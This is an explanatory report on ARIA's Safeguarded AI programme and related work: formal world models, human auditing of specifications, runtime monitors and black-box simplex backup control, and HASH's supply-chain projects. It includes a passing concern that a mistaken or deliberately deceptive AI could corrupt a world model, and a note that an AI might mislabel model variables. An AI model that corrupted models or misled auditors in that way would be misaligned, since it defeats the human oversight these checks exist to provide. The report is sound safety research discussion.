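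In January, Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) introduced notebooks that can combine models, along with new ways to analyse Petri nets. A later release let users join Petri nets by sharing places, and in June Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) added the same ability for stock-flow diagrams. At the hospital, one team could model deliveries and another the generator. The teams could then join the two models at their shared stock of fuel. Every CatColab language now supports this kind of joining.

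*Changing the frame*, an essay in Ink & Switch's research notebook that Topos Institute lists under September 2026, gives the most detailed public example of AI-assisted work in CatColab. The CatColab team uses a sample of airline itineraries that the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics publishes every quarter. The data comes in three tables: tickets (whole itineraries), markets (one direction of an itinerary) and coupons (single flights). Each coupon links to a market and to a ticket, and each market links to a ticket.

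The team wanted to learn about the data as it worked, so it asked for a loose schema rather than having an LLM work out the whole structure by itself. The schema formally described the tables and their links and treated every other column as plain text. The LLM imported the data, and an ordinary type checker verified that every link led to an existing record.

The team then added stricter rules. For example, going from a coupon to its market and then to a ticket should lead to the same ticket as the coupon's direct link. The checker can test this rule on the whole data set. If it holds, the direct link is redundant, so the team can delete its column and calculate the link when needed. The LLM also proposed rules, for example that every ticket must contain at least one market. Many of its proposals fitted the data, but some did not.

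Finally, the team asked the LLM for a larger change. The tables repeated an airport's city, state and country for each origin and destination, so the team asked for a separate "airport" type to hold this information. They first checked the result by looking at the new diagram.

In this workflow, the LLM suggests rules, an exact checker tests them, and people decide whether a failure comes from bad data or a bad rule. But all the tests could pass even if an airline had entered the wrong airport throughout. The example also comes from the tool's developers and has no dynamics or probabilities, so it offers little evidence about auditing a model of a power grid.

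The CatColab team also objects to a more radical proposal, that people should stop handling formal models and only talk to an LLM in ordinary language. The team argues that making a model forces people to clarify their ideas, but reviewing one is passive and often boring, so people miss mistakes. This is awkward for the programme, because the more AI systems write, the more of people's work is reviewing.

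### Can people check a formal statement?

Researchers have often claimed that people can interpret formal specifications, but have seldom tested this. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic, which is used to state what must happen and when. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

Siu and colleagues ran their own experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a robot game of capture the flag on a grid, along with rules for the blue team in signal temporal logic (STL). A rule might require a robot to always stay away from its opponents and to reach the flag within 20 steps. Participants decided whether every plan that followed the rules would win for blue. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that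 it allowed a plan in which blue lost. After practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases and earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

Participants got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could have expected to get 50 per cent.

Most of the errors were dangerous ones, in which participants accepted a specification that allowed blue to lose. They misjudged more than half of these specifications, but usually recognised valid ones. They may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to rule out every losing one. An auditor who made the same mistake would approve a model after finding a few trajectories that looked safe.

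Siu and colleagues presented the rules as raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, though the correlation was weak (0.28), and they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

The experiment does not show how well a professional team would audit a grid. The task was new to everyone, most participants were beginners, and they could not run the specification or search for counterexamples. On the other hand, the specifications contained 17 to 49 symbols, far fewer than a realistic model would. Siu and colleagues were unwilling to predict real-world performance from their results.

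Studies of trained readers are more encouraging but show similar problems. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer tested students on Z, a language for specifying software. The students were right about symbols 89 per cent of the time, logical implications 79 per cent and incomplete operations 63 per cent. Earlier work on Z by Vinter and colleagues found that even trained computer scientists used informal shortcuts when a specification referred to real-world things. Familiar names such as "tank" and "lockdown" make a model easier to read, but may lead readers to assume things that the formal text does not say.

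Several studies from 2026 test newer tools, but most don't measure whether people detect errors. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained graduate students rated specifications of 14 functions. Their ratings of one AI tool's specifications did not differ significantly from their ratings of the reference specifications. In *Path2Spec* (2026), two programmers gave one method's specifications an average of 3.4 and the baseline's 2.4. High ratings are weak evidence that people would notice a mistake, because participants in the STL experiment liked the English format but did no better with it. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), which tested writing, seven master's students completed 18 of the 21 verification tasks (85.7 per cent) that they attempted with an AI tool.

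*AuXSpec* (2026) provides better evidence on review. One of its authors, who had experience with the proof language Lean, compared 300 formal problems with their descriptions without AI help. For each error, the reviewer had to supply a test case that exposed it, a written explanation and a corrected file. The study confirmed errors in 22 problems, 21 found by the review and one found during an attempt to prove a theorem. The error rate was 9.7 per cent for easy problems and 5.5 per cent for hard ones, possibly because mistakes in hard problems are more difficult to spot. An expert following a strict procedure can evidently find many errors, but nobody knows how many remained.

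### Testing a specification against intent

The requirement for a test case in *AuXSpec* suggests that asking people about concrete cases works better than careful reading. Lahiri calls the translation of what a user wants into checkable specifications "intent formalization", and argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right. Even a request to "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] is ambiguous, because the user may want [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4].

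Lahiri describes two tests that use a set *T* of examples, each with an input *i* and a known correct output *o*. Let *S* be the specification.

- *S* is sound for *T* if it accepts every correct pair (*i*, *o*).
- The completeness of *S* is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, where the tester makes the wrong outputs by altering correct ones.

"Sound" means something different here than in "sound overapproximation", because a specification can be sound in Lahiri's sense and still be far too permissive.

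In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required everything in the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the specification accepts the correct result, [2, 3]. Of four altered results, it correctly rejects [2, 3, 4] and [2, 2, 3] but wrongly accepts [2] and the empty list, because it doesn't require the result to include every shared element. Its completeness on these four is therefore 50 per cent, and adding the missing requirement raises it to 100 per cent. Across the whole evaluation, automated tests found three wrongly labelled specifications and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors, all of which the human reviewers had missed.

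TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped to develop, finds examples on which several candidate programs disagree, and the user chooses the right answer. In a small study using benchmark problems, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 84 per cent of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40 per cent without it.

The same method could work for world models, with trajectories in place of outputs. The hospital manager's requirement has at least two formal versions, one that forbids an empty tank at any time and one that forbids it only during a power cut. The assistant could show the manager a day on which the tank is empty at noon, a lorry refills it at three, and the power fails at six. If the manager finds this acceptable, the stricter version is wrong. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest showing people example runs and asking them to choose between specifications instead of approving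 a single one, which might reduce people's tendency to say yes.

Individual trajectories cannot show whether a limit on probability is right. If the annual risk of running out is one in 4,000, a hundred simulated years have a 97.5 per cent chance of including no failure. The results would probably look the same to the manager if the risk were one in a million.

Of the three checks in an audit, the tools help most with intent, because people can answer questions about examples more easily than they can work out everything a formula allows. Diagrams and translations make the text more readable, but the STL experiment suggests that they do little by themselves to improve judgement. For correspondence, tools can show the consequences of a model to people who know the real system, as the sample trajectory did with the fuel tank. The tools cannot supply knowledge that none of these people have,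 so it must come from measurements.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Someone also has to choose the limit. An engineer can calculate that the hospital faces a risk of one in 4,000 per year, but the calculation does not determine whether patients should bear that risk to save the cost of a larger tank. Dalrymple warned that a method for making AI follow arbitrary specifications creates a substantial risk that those specifications will not reflect the views of everyone they affect.

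The sociotechnical strand is supposed to address this problem. ARIA asked researchers in economics, law, politics and the social sciences to work on ways to govern the technology through representative deliberation. Dalrymple had wanted them to develop processes for groups to deliberate about risk, and for deciding whether each new deployment, release or publication should go ahead. Ammann put more emphasis on institutions, asking how people could hold them to account and contest their decisions after deployment.

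Both directors also wanted quantitative bargaining methods for combining people's preferences. The best-known method, from the mathematician John Nash, measures each group's gain relative to having no agreement and picks the option with the largest product of gains. Suppose patients and taxpayers are choosing a limit on the hospital's annual risk, with these invented gains.

| Limit on annual risk | Patients' gain | Taxpayers' gain | Sum | Product |
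|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 |

Adding up the gains favours the weakest limit, mainly because taxpayers save so much. Nash's method favours the middle one, which leaves both groups reasonably well off. However, its answer depends on what would happen without an agreement, so a group that could live comfortably with no deal has an advantage. The method also requires numbers for preferences that people may never have thought about. Ammann wants methods that can handle the more realistic case, where information about preferences is partial or uncertain.

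Deliberation also depends on people understanding what they are agreeing to. If even formal-methods specialists misread short specifications, patients and taxpayers will need plain-language summaries and example cases. Someone would then have to test whether the plain-language version people agreed to meant the same thing as the formal specification used in the proof.

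## What connects the model's terms to the world

Even when everyone agrees on what a specification means, its terms still have to stand for the right things in the world. A proof cannot establish that they do, because it remains valid if someone consistently renames all its variables.

Suppose an AI controls the cooling in a server room. The variable *T* stands for the room's temperature in degrees Celsius, and the specification requires *T* to stay below 50. In the model, *T* rises by 0 to 3 degrees a minute while the cooling is off. The cooling takes a minute to start, and *T* can keep rising at the same rate until it does. After that, *T* holds steady or falls by up to 4 degrees a minute.

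If *T* is replaced with *L* throughout, and "cooling" with "pump", the result could equally describe the depth of water in a tank, in centimetres. A checker that accepts the proof about *T* will also accept the proof about *L*, because it only tests whether each step follows the rules for manipulating symbols. Adding the unit "degrees" doesn't rule out the water-tank reading, because "degrees" is also a symbol that can be renamed.

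A more detailed model fits fewer real systems, but it usually still fits more than one. For example, the air near a vent might warm and cool half as fast as the rest of the room and still satisfy every rule in this model.

The renaming argument implies that the link between *T* and the room has to come from outside the formal system. People decide what *T* stands for, an instrument supplies its value, and procedures such as calibration keep the instrument accurate. The argument does not appear in ARIA's documents, but it supports their demand for human audits.

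### Expert audit and the choice of domain

The audits that Dalrymple wanted can test a model's rules against established science. For the server room, an engineer could check the figure of 3 degrees a minute. The servers give off at most 60 kilowatts, enough to warm the room's 1,000 cubic metres of air by about 3 degrees a minute. The racks and walls also absorb heat, so the real rise should be slower. This audit shows that the rule agrees with established physics and with what the engineer knows about the room. It cannot reveal a fact that the documents omit and the engineer doesn't know.

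Auditors can also overlook errors in a model they fully understand. In a footnote, Dalrymple warned that even a fully transparent model has free parameters, and that in areas such as crime, both the parameters and the overall structure can encode bias "in hard-to-notice ways". For instance, if modellers use arrest records to supply a variable called "crime", it will partly measure where the police patrol, and an auditor who reads only the equations will not notice.

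The founding thesis tried to make audits easier by choosing suitable domains. Two of its seven criteria concern how well people can know the system:

- The domain should be "known in principle". Scientists should broadly agree on how it works and be able to measure it in enough detail. The difficulty should come from the number of moving parts or, less preferably, from slow computation.
- It should be "predictable in principle", which means that small differences in the starting conditions should not swamp the predictions.

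Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, similarly thought the approach suited electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. A grid operator can predict the total demand of a million households without predicting any one of them. Where a model must include individuals, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to cover them all.

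These criteria make it more likely that a good model exists and that someone is qualified to audit it. But they apply to a whole domain, and the model's terms can still fail to match the world in a particular building. For example, an auditor can't work out where a particular thermometer is from physicists' agreement about how heat flows.

Some of the domains Dalrymple was considering also fit the criteria poorly, including weather prediction, which is sensitive to starting conditions, and research planning, which has no comparable body of settled science. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann selects domains by their social or economic value and by how far they extend formal methods, without repeating the two criteria.

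### Fitting a model to data

When experts cannot derive part of a model, it can be fitted to measurements. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation fitted to data. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers represented it with three extra springs. A real bat has no such springs, but the simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error, so Ammann suggested monitoring the real data for departures from the simulation.

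A good fit shows that the model reproduces the readings under conditions like those in the data, but it provides little evidence about rare events. To support a risk limit of one in a million per hour with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need more than 300 years of operation without a failure. In practice, they have to derive such limits from the model's structure, which needs its own justification.

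A good fit also doesn't show what the readings measure. If the engineers estimated the warming rate from a thermometer near the vent, they would find a maximum of 1.5 degrees a minute, half the room's rate. Their model would still predict that thermometer's future readings very well.

### Monitoring and backup control

Once a system is running, engineers can compare the model's predictions with new data. Dalrymple wanted runtime monitors to focus on the sensor inputs and estimates that the safety proof depends on. If *T* rises for several minutes with the cooling on, at least one of the proof's assumptions is false, and a backup should take over.

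*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives a general reason for such safeguards. Architecture, testing and verification cannot guarantee that a system with learned components will encounter only behaviour that people anticipated before deployment. Switching the AI off may not be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a moving self-driving car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state.

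In the traditional version of the simplex design, engineers have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe, which is difficult for many systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with checks during operation. In the server room, each one-minute cycle would have five steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command, such as leaving the cooling off.
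2. The baseline controller turns this into a plan that begins with the proposed command, such as "off, then on".
3. The decision module uses the model to check the plan against every disturbance the model allows, assuming that the last command repeats forever. If *T* always stays below 50, this plan replaces the one in storage. Otherwise, the stored plan remains.
4. The decision module sends the first command of the stored plan to the cooling system and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and repeats it.
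5. The temperature changes, and the next cycle begins.

Suppose *T* is 42 and the plan is "off, then on". The temperature could reach 45 after one minute and 48 after the second, while the cooling starts, but would rise no further. The decision module accepts the plan, leaves the cooling off and keeps "on" stored. If *T* is 45 a minute later, the same plan could lead to 51, so the decision module rejects it and sends the stored command instead. The cooling starts, and *T* goes no higher than 48. Once the room has cooled to 41, the advanced controller can turn the cooling off again.

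Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that this design is safe whatever the two controllers do, provided it starts with a safe plan. If the baseline controller proposes "off" forever, the check fails and the stored plan continues. The stored plan also continues if a check takes too long. In one of their case studies, neural networks guiding a group of F-16 aircraft cause a collision when they have direct control. With the black-box simplex design, 15 aircraft cross a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

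The proof depends on a correct decision module, which needs an accurate model of the system. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider this too great a burden, because conventional control theory needs one too. Their proof also takes the system's current state as given, so the decision module must receive the room's true temperature, or at least a range that contains it.

A separate monitor is useful because the decision module checks only whether a plan would be safe if the model were right. The monitor checks for evidence that the model is wrong. If the cooling system has broken, the stored command to turn it on will not help, and the room needs a backup that relies on weaker assumptions, such as cutting power to the servers. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something similar for self-driving cars, where the backup has its own world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

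A monitor may still raise the alarm too late. If the room is at 48 degrees when the cooling fails, it could pass 50 within a minute. Engineers can make the monitor more sensitive, but this produces more false alarms. Even with a perfect model, a monitor that checks every minute and sounds the alarm whenever a reading's predicted probability is below one in 1,000 would raise about 1.4 false alarms a day.

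In a comment on Ammann's article, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted, welcomed the plan for monitoring but said that monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair objection to anyone who presents the proof as an unconditional promise about the world, but it applies less to a conditional guarantee, because the monitor tests some of the conditions.

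### Linking a proof to a machine

A company could also present a valid proof about one controller while selling another. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes, asks how anyone can know that "the machine described by the proof is this machine". The circuits might not match the design, or might contain manufacturing defects or backdoors.

Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication. The certificate could include a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the controller's code. A secure chip in the machine would calculate the hash of the running code and sign it with a secret key. A regulator could then check the signature and compare the two hashes. This would show whether the machine is running the certified code, provided nobody has tampered with the chip. In 2026, Ammann listed research on confidential computing and supply-chain security as a starting point, but said adapting it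 would take further work.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe devices that erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them, and manufacturers could protect sensors in the same way. The regulator could then confirm which sensor produced a reading, but not where the sensor was, because its signatures would still be valid if someone moved it intact across the room.

### A sensor in the wrong place

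Ammann's example of a sound overapproximation is a model that specifies only that the temperature will be below 50 degrees.

Suppose engineers have proved this for the server room, but the sensor that supplies *T* is beside a vent that blows in air at 20 degrees. The sensor measures an equal mixture of vent air and room air, so it reads 40 degrees when the room is at 60.

The monitor detects no disagreement because the reading is below 50 and rises by at most 1.5 degrees a minute, within the model's limit of 3. The decision module calculates that the plan "off, then on" will raise *T* no higher than 46, so it leaves the cooling off. It will keep accepting this plan until the reading reaches 44, by which time the room is at 68. In the worst case, the room could reach almost 74 degrees while the sensor reads 47. The proved limit of 50 holds throughout for the air around the sensor.

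| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Steps of the proof with the rules of logic | Passes |
| Type checker | Units of connected variables | Passes, because both are in degrees |
| Runtime monitor | Readings with the model's predictions | Passes |
| Second thermometer beside the vent | Two readings from the same place | Passes, because both read 40 |
| Signed readings | The sensor's identity with the official record | Passes, because it is the right sensor |
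| Heat calculation | The measured warming with the servers' power use | Shows a rise half as fast as expected |
| Thermometer in the middle of the room | The value of *T* with the room's temperature | Fails, because *T* is 40 and the room is at 60 |

The heat calculation gives a useful clue, but engineers might attribute the slow rise to the heat that the racks and walls absorb. The reliable check is to trace *T* to its instrument, find out where it is, and take an independent measurement in the place the specification concerns.

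The auditors also have to run this test while the servers are working, because before anyone switches them on, the room and the incoming air may both be at 20 degrees, and the two thermometers will agree. They should repeat it whenever someone moves the sensor or changes the airflow. Neither of the programme's theses describes this test, although it would fit within the audits they call for.

Recent work on simplex controllers supports this kind of check. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that a safety case must analyse the sensors and power supplies that channels share, and show that the decision module detects hazards early enough. In the server room, the monitor, the decision module and both controllers depend on the same misplaced sensor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that duplicate components can share faults, and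 that using different sensing methods reduces this risk. A thermal camera pointed at the racks would therefore be more useful than a second thermometer beside the vent.

Testing in stages can help too. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tested a simplex controller first on its own modelled equations, then in a more realistic simulator, and finally on a physical platform. Only the physical test could have exposed a badly placed sensor, and only with an independent measurement of the result.

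Cautious models make monitoring harder. The model allows any rise from 0 to 3 degrees a minute, so a sensor that registers only half the change still gives readings within those limits. Narrower predictions would expose more errors but would also be more likely to exclude temperature changes that can occur in the room. Engineers could use one model with wide limits for the proof and another with narrow predictions for the monitor.

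### Levels of world model

The levels of world model in Dalrymple and colleagues' scale also differ in what connects a model's terms to the world. The last column of this table is an inference from the renaming argument, not part of that scale.

| Level | World model | What connects its terms to the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the AI's design | Whatever produced the training data |
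| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The instruments that supplied its data |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have made | Overlap with models that scientists already understand |
| 3 | One or more causal models that domain experts have fully audited | The experts' knowledge of the system |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | The definitions of physical quantities, and measurements of the starting conditions |
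| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Only the connections to the AI's own inputs and outputs |

The founding thesis calls for human audits, which is closest to level 3, but Dalrymple wrote in the revised edition that the machine-learning strand would pursue levels 2 to 4. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow different levels for different parts of one system, since engineers can model a machine more rigorously than they can model its users.

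At level 4, the proof relates a detailed physical model to a simpler one, using a looser version of the maps that compare systems in the modelling language. If the detailed model can step from one state to another, the simpler model must be able to step between the simplified versions of those states, but it may also allow other steps.

This would be a major achievement, but it relates one mathematical model to another, and engineers would still have to connect the quantities in the physical model to the actual room. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, noting that even perfect knowledge of physical laws would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to people. The answer also depends on facts about human cells, which scientists have to observe. A level 4 proof would not reveal the misplaced sensor, because the air beside the vent obeys the same laws as the air in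 the rest of the room.

### Who introduces the terms

If engineers trained a neural network to predict the server room's behaviour, nothing inside it would be labelled "temperature". To write a specification in the network's terms, they would have to find a combination of internal values that represented the temperature. They would then need evidence that the combination still represented it in conditions they had not tested. This would be harder for a concept such as injury, which no instrument measures directly.

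An engineer who writes the model by hand does not have to search a learned model for the concept, because she decides what *T* stands for before she writes the equations. Dalrymple and colleagues think that building a model by hand probably gives the best understanding of its assumptions and of where it applies. But the engineer's decision does not ensure that *T* corresponds to what she intended. The sensor may be in the wrong place, and a colleague who takes over the model may misunderstand what she meant.

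It may also be impossible to write every term by hand. A household robot's specification might refer to a "person", which no engineer can define as a formula over camera pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the option of writing the specification in logic but letting neural networks connect some human concepts to physical states. The word "person" would appear in a readable formula, and a network would determine when it applied. If the network failed to recognise someone under a blanket, the robot could harm that person without violating the specification. The engineers would again have to find out what a learned component represented.

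An AI system that helps write a model can reintroduce the same difficulty by giving a variable a familiar name that does not match its definition. For example, it might label the sensor's value "room temperature" because similar models use that name. An auditor could guard against this by replacing the names with neutral labels, then working out what each variable stands for from the equations and data sources. Renaming does not affect the proof, so this test would be safe to try.

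An assistant might also invent a variable that has no ordinary name. Dalrymple included "compressed latent representations" among the things AI might discover in measurements. These are small sets of numbers that summarise a much larger set. One of these numbers might predict overheating better than any single thermometer reading, but an expert on cooling would not already know what it meant.

The three springs in the table-tennis robot example do not exist, but the simulation can still be useful if it predicts the ball's movement. Modellers mainly need a reliable correspondence for terms that appear in the specification, receive data from instruments or send commands to machines. They can treat other terms as calculating devices, but experts cannot check those terms directly against what they know. Confidence in them has to come from testing their predictions or proving a limit on their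 error.

In her 2025 article, Ammann argued against fully automating world modelling, because a mistaken or deliberately deceptive AI could corrupt the model. She wanted to train narrow AI systems to assist human experts, who would ideally still be able to audit everything. The programme now relies on general frontier models, which may write better drafts, but auditors cannot assume that a capable system means the same thing by a word as they do.

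### From correctness to consistency

Ammann suggested that scientific modelling, in fields such as climate, epidemics and the wider economy, may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". The aim in these fields is to make models more useful and easier to audit, rather than to certify an autonomous system. She did not define consistency, so any detailed account of what she meant is an interpretation.

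One plausible reading is that software would check whether a model contradicts itself, the available evidence or other models it has to work with. For instance, it could detect that two parts of an epidemic model assume different populations, or rule out a model whose predictions conflict with hospital records. A model could pass these checks and still identify the wrong causes.

Suppose each infected person infects 1.6 others on average before a lockdown and 0.8 during it. Three teams agree on these figures but disagree about why transmission fell. The lockdown order may have caused the whole reduction, or people's own caution may have caused part of it. Suppose also that people remain equally cautious after the order ends.

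| Model | Reduction from caution | Further reduction from the order | Infections per person during lockdown | Infections per person after the order ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| B | 30% | 29% | 0.8 | 1.12 |
| C | 45% | 9% | 0.8 | 0.88 |

All three models are consistent with the two measurements. The epidemic grows again under A and B but continues to shrink under C. A checker could prove that each prediction follows from its model, but it could not determine which model to believe. It could also prove that if one of the three models were right, ending the order would leave the figure between 0.88 and 1.6.

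This is a reasonable target for advice to a government, because it keeps the disagreement visible. It is much weaker than the assurance an autonomous controller needs, since a model can be consistent with all its data and still be wrong. The server-room model, for example, agreed with every reading from its misplaced sensor. In the epidemic, researchers could look for regions where people became cautious before any order took effect. If transmission there had already fallen by nearly half, model C would become more plausible than A.

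## What the application projects have shown

ARIA (2024) offered £5.4m to a first set of ten application teams to find out how well these methods work in real industries, and planned a second phase, worth £8.4m, about a year later. Each team was to ask potential customers what they needed and write simplified specifications for particular uses. ARIA meant to use these specifications as benchmarks for the whole programme. For ARIA, success depended on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain".

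After ARIA cancelled the second phase and the machine-learning strand, the nine teams it had chosen could still build models and write specifications, but they had no gatekeeper to test.

### Supply chains for medicines

The most detailed public account comes from SAILS, a project on supply chains for medicines and chemicals. HASH, a software start-up, leads the project and announced it in *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) as a partnership with computer scientists at Oxford. During 2025 the team held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. The team used the interviews to compile a library of supply-chain processes and worked with Oxford and other ARIA-funded teams to translate the library into mathematical models.

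HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports everyday examples of the correspondence problem from the professionals. Planning software often contains standard times for making or transporting a product that differ considerably from the real ones. Planners know this and correct the results by hand, as they do with forecasts that are always too high or always too low for certain markets. If a modeller copied the "lead time" from a company's database without talking to its planners, any proof would be about a number the planners don't trust. Much of the planners' reasoning, including when they may bend a rule, is not written down.

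Safety terms are much easier to define for some of HASH's six proposed uses than for others. For scaling up a drug from the laboratory to the factory, the limits concern temperature, heating rate, pressure and stirrer speed, which instruments can measure. For responding to a shortage, the system must avoid "disproportionate harm to specific geographies or patient groups", and people would have to agree on what counts as disproportionate. For planning factories five to ten years ahead, HASH expects to offer only probability estimates under different assumptions.

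Shipping vaccines falls between these extremes. A typical vaccine has to stay between 2 and 8 degrees, and a monitor travels with the shipment. HASH wants an AI system to predict when the temperature will leave this range and act beforehand, for example by changing the route or pausing the journey in cold storage. HASH's Dei Vilkinsons explains in Ink & Switch's research notebook that the team models such a journey as a Petri net, in which each token is a batch of vaccine and each place is a stage such as "vehicle", "warehouse" or "quarantine". Each token carries quantities that change continuously and partly at random, such as the batch's temperature and remaining shelf life.

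Such nets are as expressive as general stochastic hybrid systems, the class of models for which the theory strand still lacked a published doctrine. HASH could proceed without one because researchers had already developed this kind of net. The team has released Petrinaut, an open-source library for working with them. However, software may still be unable to prove much about a model written in this form, and Vilkinsons does not report a proof.

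An example with invented numbers shows what such a proof would need. A batch at 5 degrees is waiting at customs, where it warms by 0.2 to 0.4 degrees an hour. It will reach 8 degrees after 7.5 hours at the earliest. If 3 per cent of shipments on this route wait longer than that, the upper probability of a breach is 0.03. A specification that limits this probability to 0.01 would therefore rule out waiting, and the controller would have to put the batch in cold storage.

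The warming rate would come from tests of the packaging, and the 3 per cent from records of past shipments. HASH lists both kinds of data as requirements. But Vilkinsons argues that the method is most valuable in emergencies, when demand surges while staff are short and ports are closed, and customs records from ordinary months are a poor guide to those conditions.

HASH's safety rules for these shipments also need more work before anyone could prove them:

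- The system must never recommend an action that increases the risk of a breach. Like the harm bound, this rule needs a baseline. It could also forbid a slightly riskier route that would get the vaccine to patients before they ran out.
- The system must always detect a breach correctly. This depends on the monitor as well as on the AI, so the model would have to include the monitor's faults and its position in the container.
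- The system must never deliver a batch that has failed or still needs an assessment. HASH defines a breach by the monitor's readings, but whether a batch has failed depends on what the heat did to the vaccine. A separate model of how the product degrades has to connect the two.

HASH's report does not include a formal version of these rules, a proof or a measured improvement. The team developed its prototypes on synthetic data, partly because companies were reluctant to share their own. This is a reasonable way to build software but a weak test of a model, because if the team had misunderstood how long quality checks take, its synthetic data could easily contain the same mistake. HASH acknowledges that it still needs real data to validate a solution for a particular customer. The large sums in its report, such as the $35bn the pharmaceutical industry is said to lose each year when products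 get too hot or cold, are the size of the problem, not the amount HASH's system can save.

The project's clearest finding is that a lot of work has to come before any guarantee. The most consistent obstacle was a lack of usable data, and suppliers were sometimes unable or unwilling to provide theirs. HASH now proposes that companies begin by combining their databases and writing down how they make decisions. They would then add monitoring, prediction and recommendations that people approve, and let the AI act by itself only at the end. Most of the people interviewed did not want full automation soon. When they could not see the reasons for an AI's recommendation, they often repeated the analysis themselves, which added to their work.

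HASH planned to test its most promising ideas with multinational companies in 2026. ARIA says on its programme page that the team has "identified and validated" these applications, but "validated" may mean only that practitioners found them plausible. Neither organisation had published results from a pilot by early October 2026.

Much less has been published about the projects in energy, transport, telecommunications and clinical trials. The University of Oxford announced what its energy and business-process teams intended to do, but no team in these fields appears to have published a proof or a measured result from its ARIA project. The lack of published results doesn't show that the work failed. ARIA considered extending a few of the original projects that had made exceptional progress, but didn't name them.

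### The proposed firewall

When Dalrymple explained the change of direction to ARIA in November 2025, his "leading hypothesis" for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent commands over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet. The firewall would protect the connection between two sites in such a system. Dalrymple also expected results sooner in information technology, where a team can test and improve its work much faster than in a physical industry.

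Suppose a firewall stands between a control room and an electrical substation. Its specification allows it to forward a message only if the message carries a valid signature from a device on an approved list. The message, signature and list are all strings of bits that the program handles directly, so nobody has to estimate them the way they would estimate a customs delay. A proof can cover every possible message, including those no attacker has thought of yet.

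But an administrator puts a key on the list because they believe it belongs to a computer in the control room. If a thief has taken that computer, or the administrator has entered the wrong key, the firewall will forward the attacker's commands, as its specification allows. The correspondence problem is much smaller but remains wherever a string of bits stands for a person, a machine or a permission.

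The firewall was still a proposal in October 2026. Ammann asked for components that protect network boundaries in the call for proposals she opened in May, but none of her six detailed examples was a firewall. The closest was software that decides which devices may connect to each other over WireGuard, a system of encrypted network tunnels. ARIA's brief public description of the projects it chose does not mention a firewall either.

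### HACMS and seL4

The main precedent for these projects is HACMS, a programme Kathleen Fisher led at DARPA. It ran from 2012 to 2017 and built vehicle software meant to resist hacking, including software for quadcopters and a helicopter. One of its most important components was the seL4 microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory.

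The developers of the seL4 kernel wrote an abstract specification of how it should behave and proved that its C code always follows the specification. The proof rules out many of the errors that attackers exploit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Further proofs showed that the kernel can keep programs separate, so an attacker who takes over a camera's software cannot use it to alter the flight software's memory.

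HACMS then tested this separation on Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The attackers started with access to one part of its computer system and spent six weeks trying to reach the essential functions, but failed. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes the result as software that "expert red teams could not break".

The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the kernel and about 600 lines of assembly were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors. The attackers in HACMS could try to exploit anything the proofs had assumed or left out, so the exercise was a useful addition to the proofs. Still, their failure shows only that one team did not succeed in six weeks.

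HACMS is good evidence that people can specify and verify important software. But seL4's developers didn't have to model how a helicopter flies, so HACMS provides little support for Safeguarded AI's original plan to guarantee the behaviour of a power grid or a supply chain.

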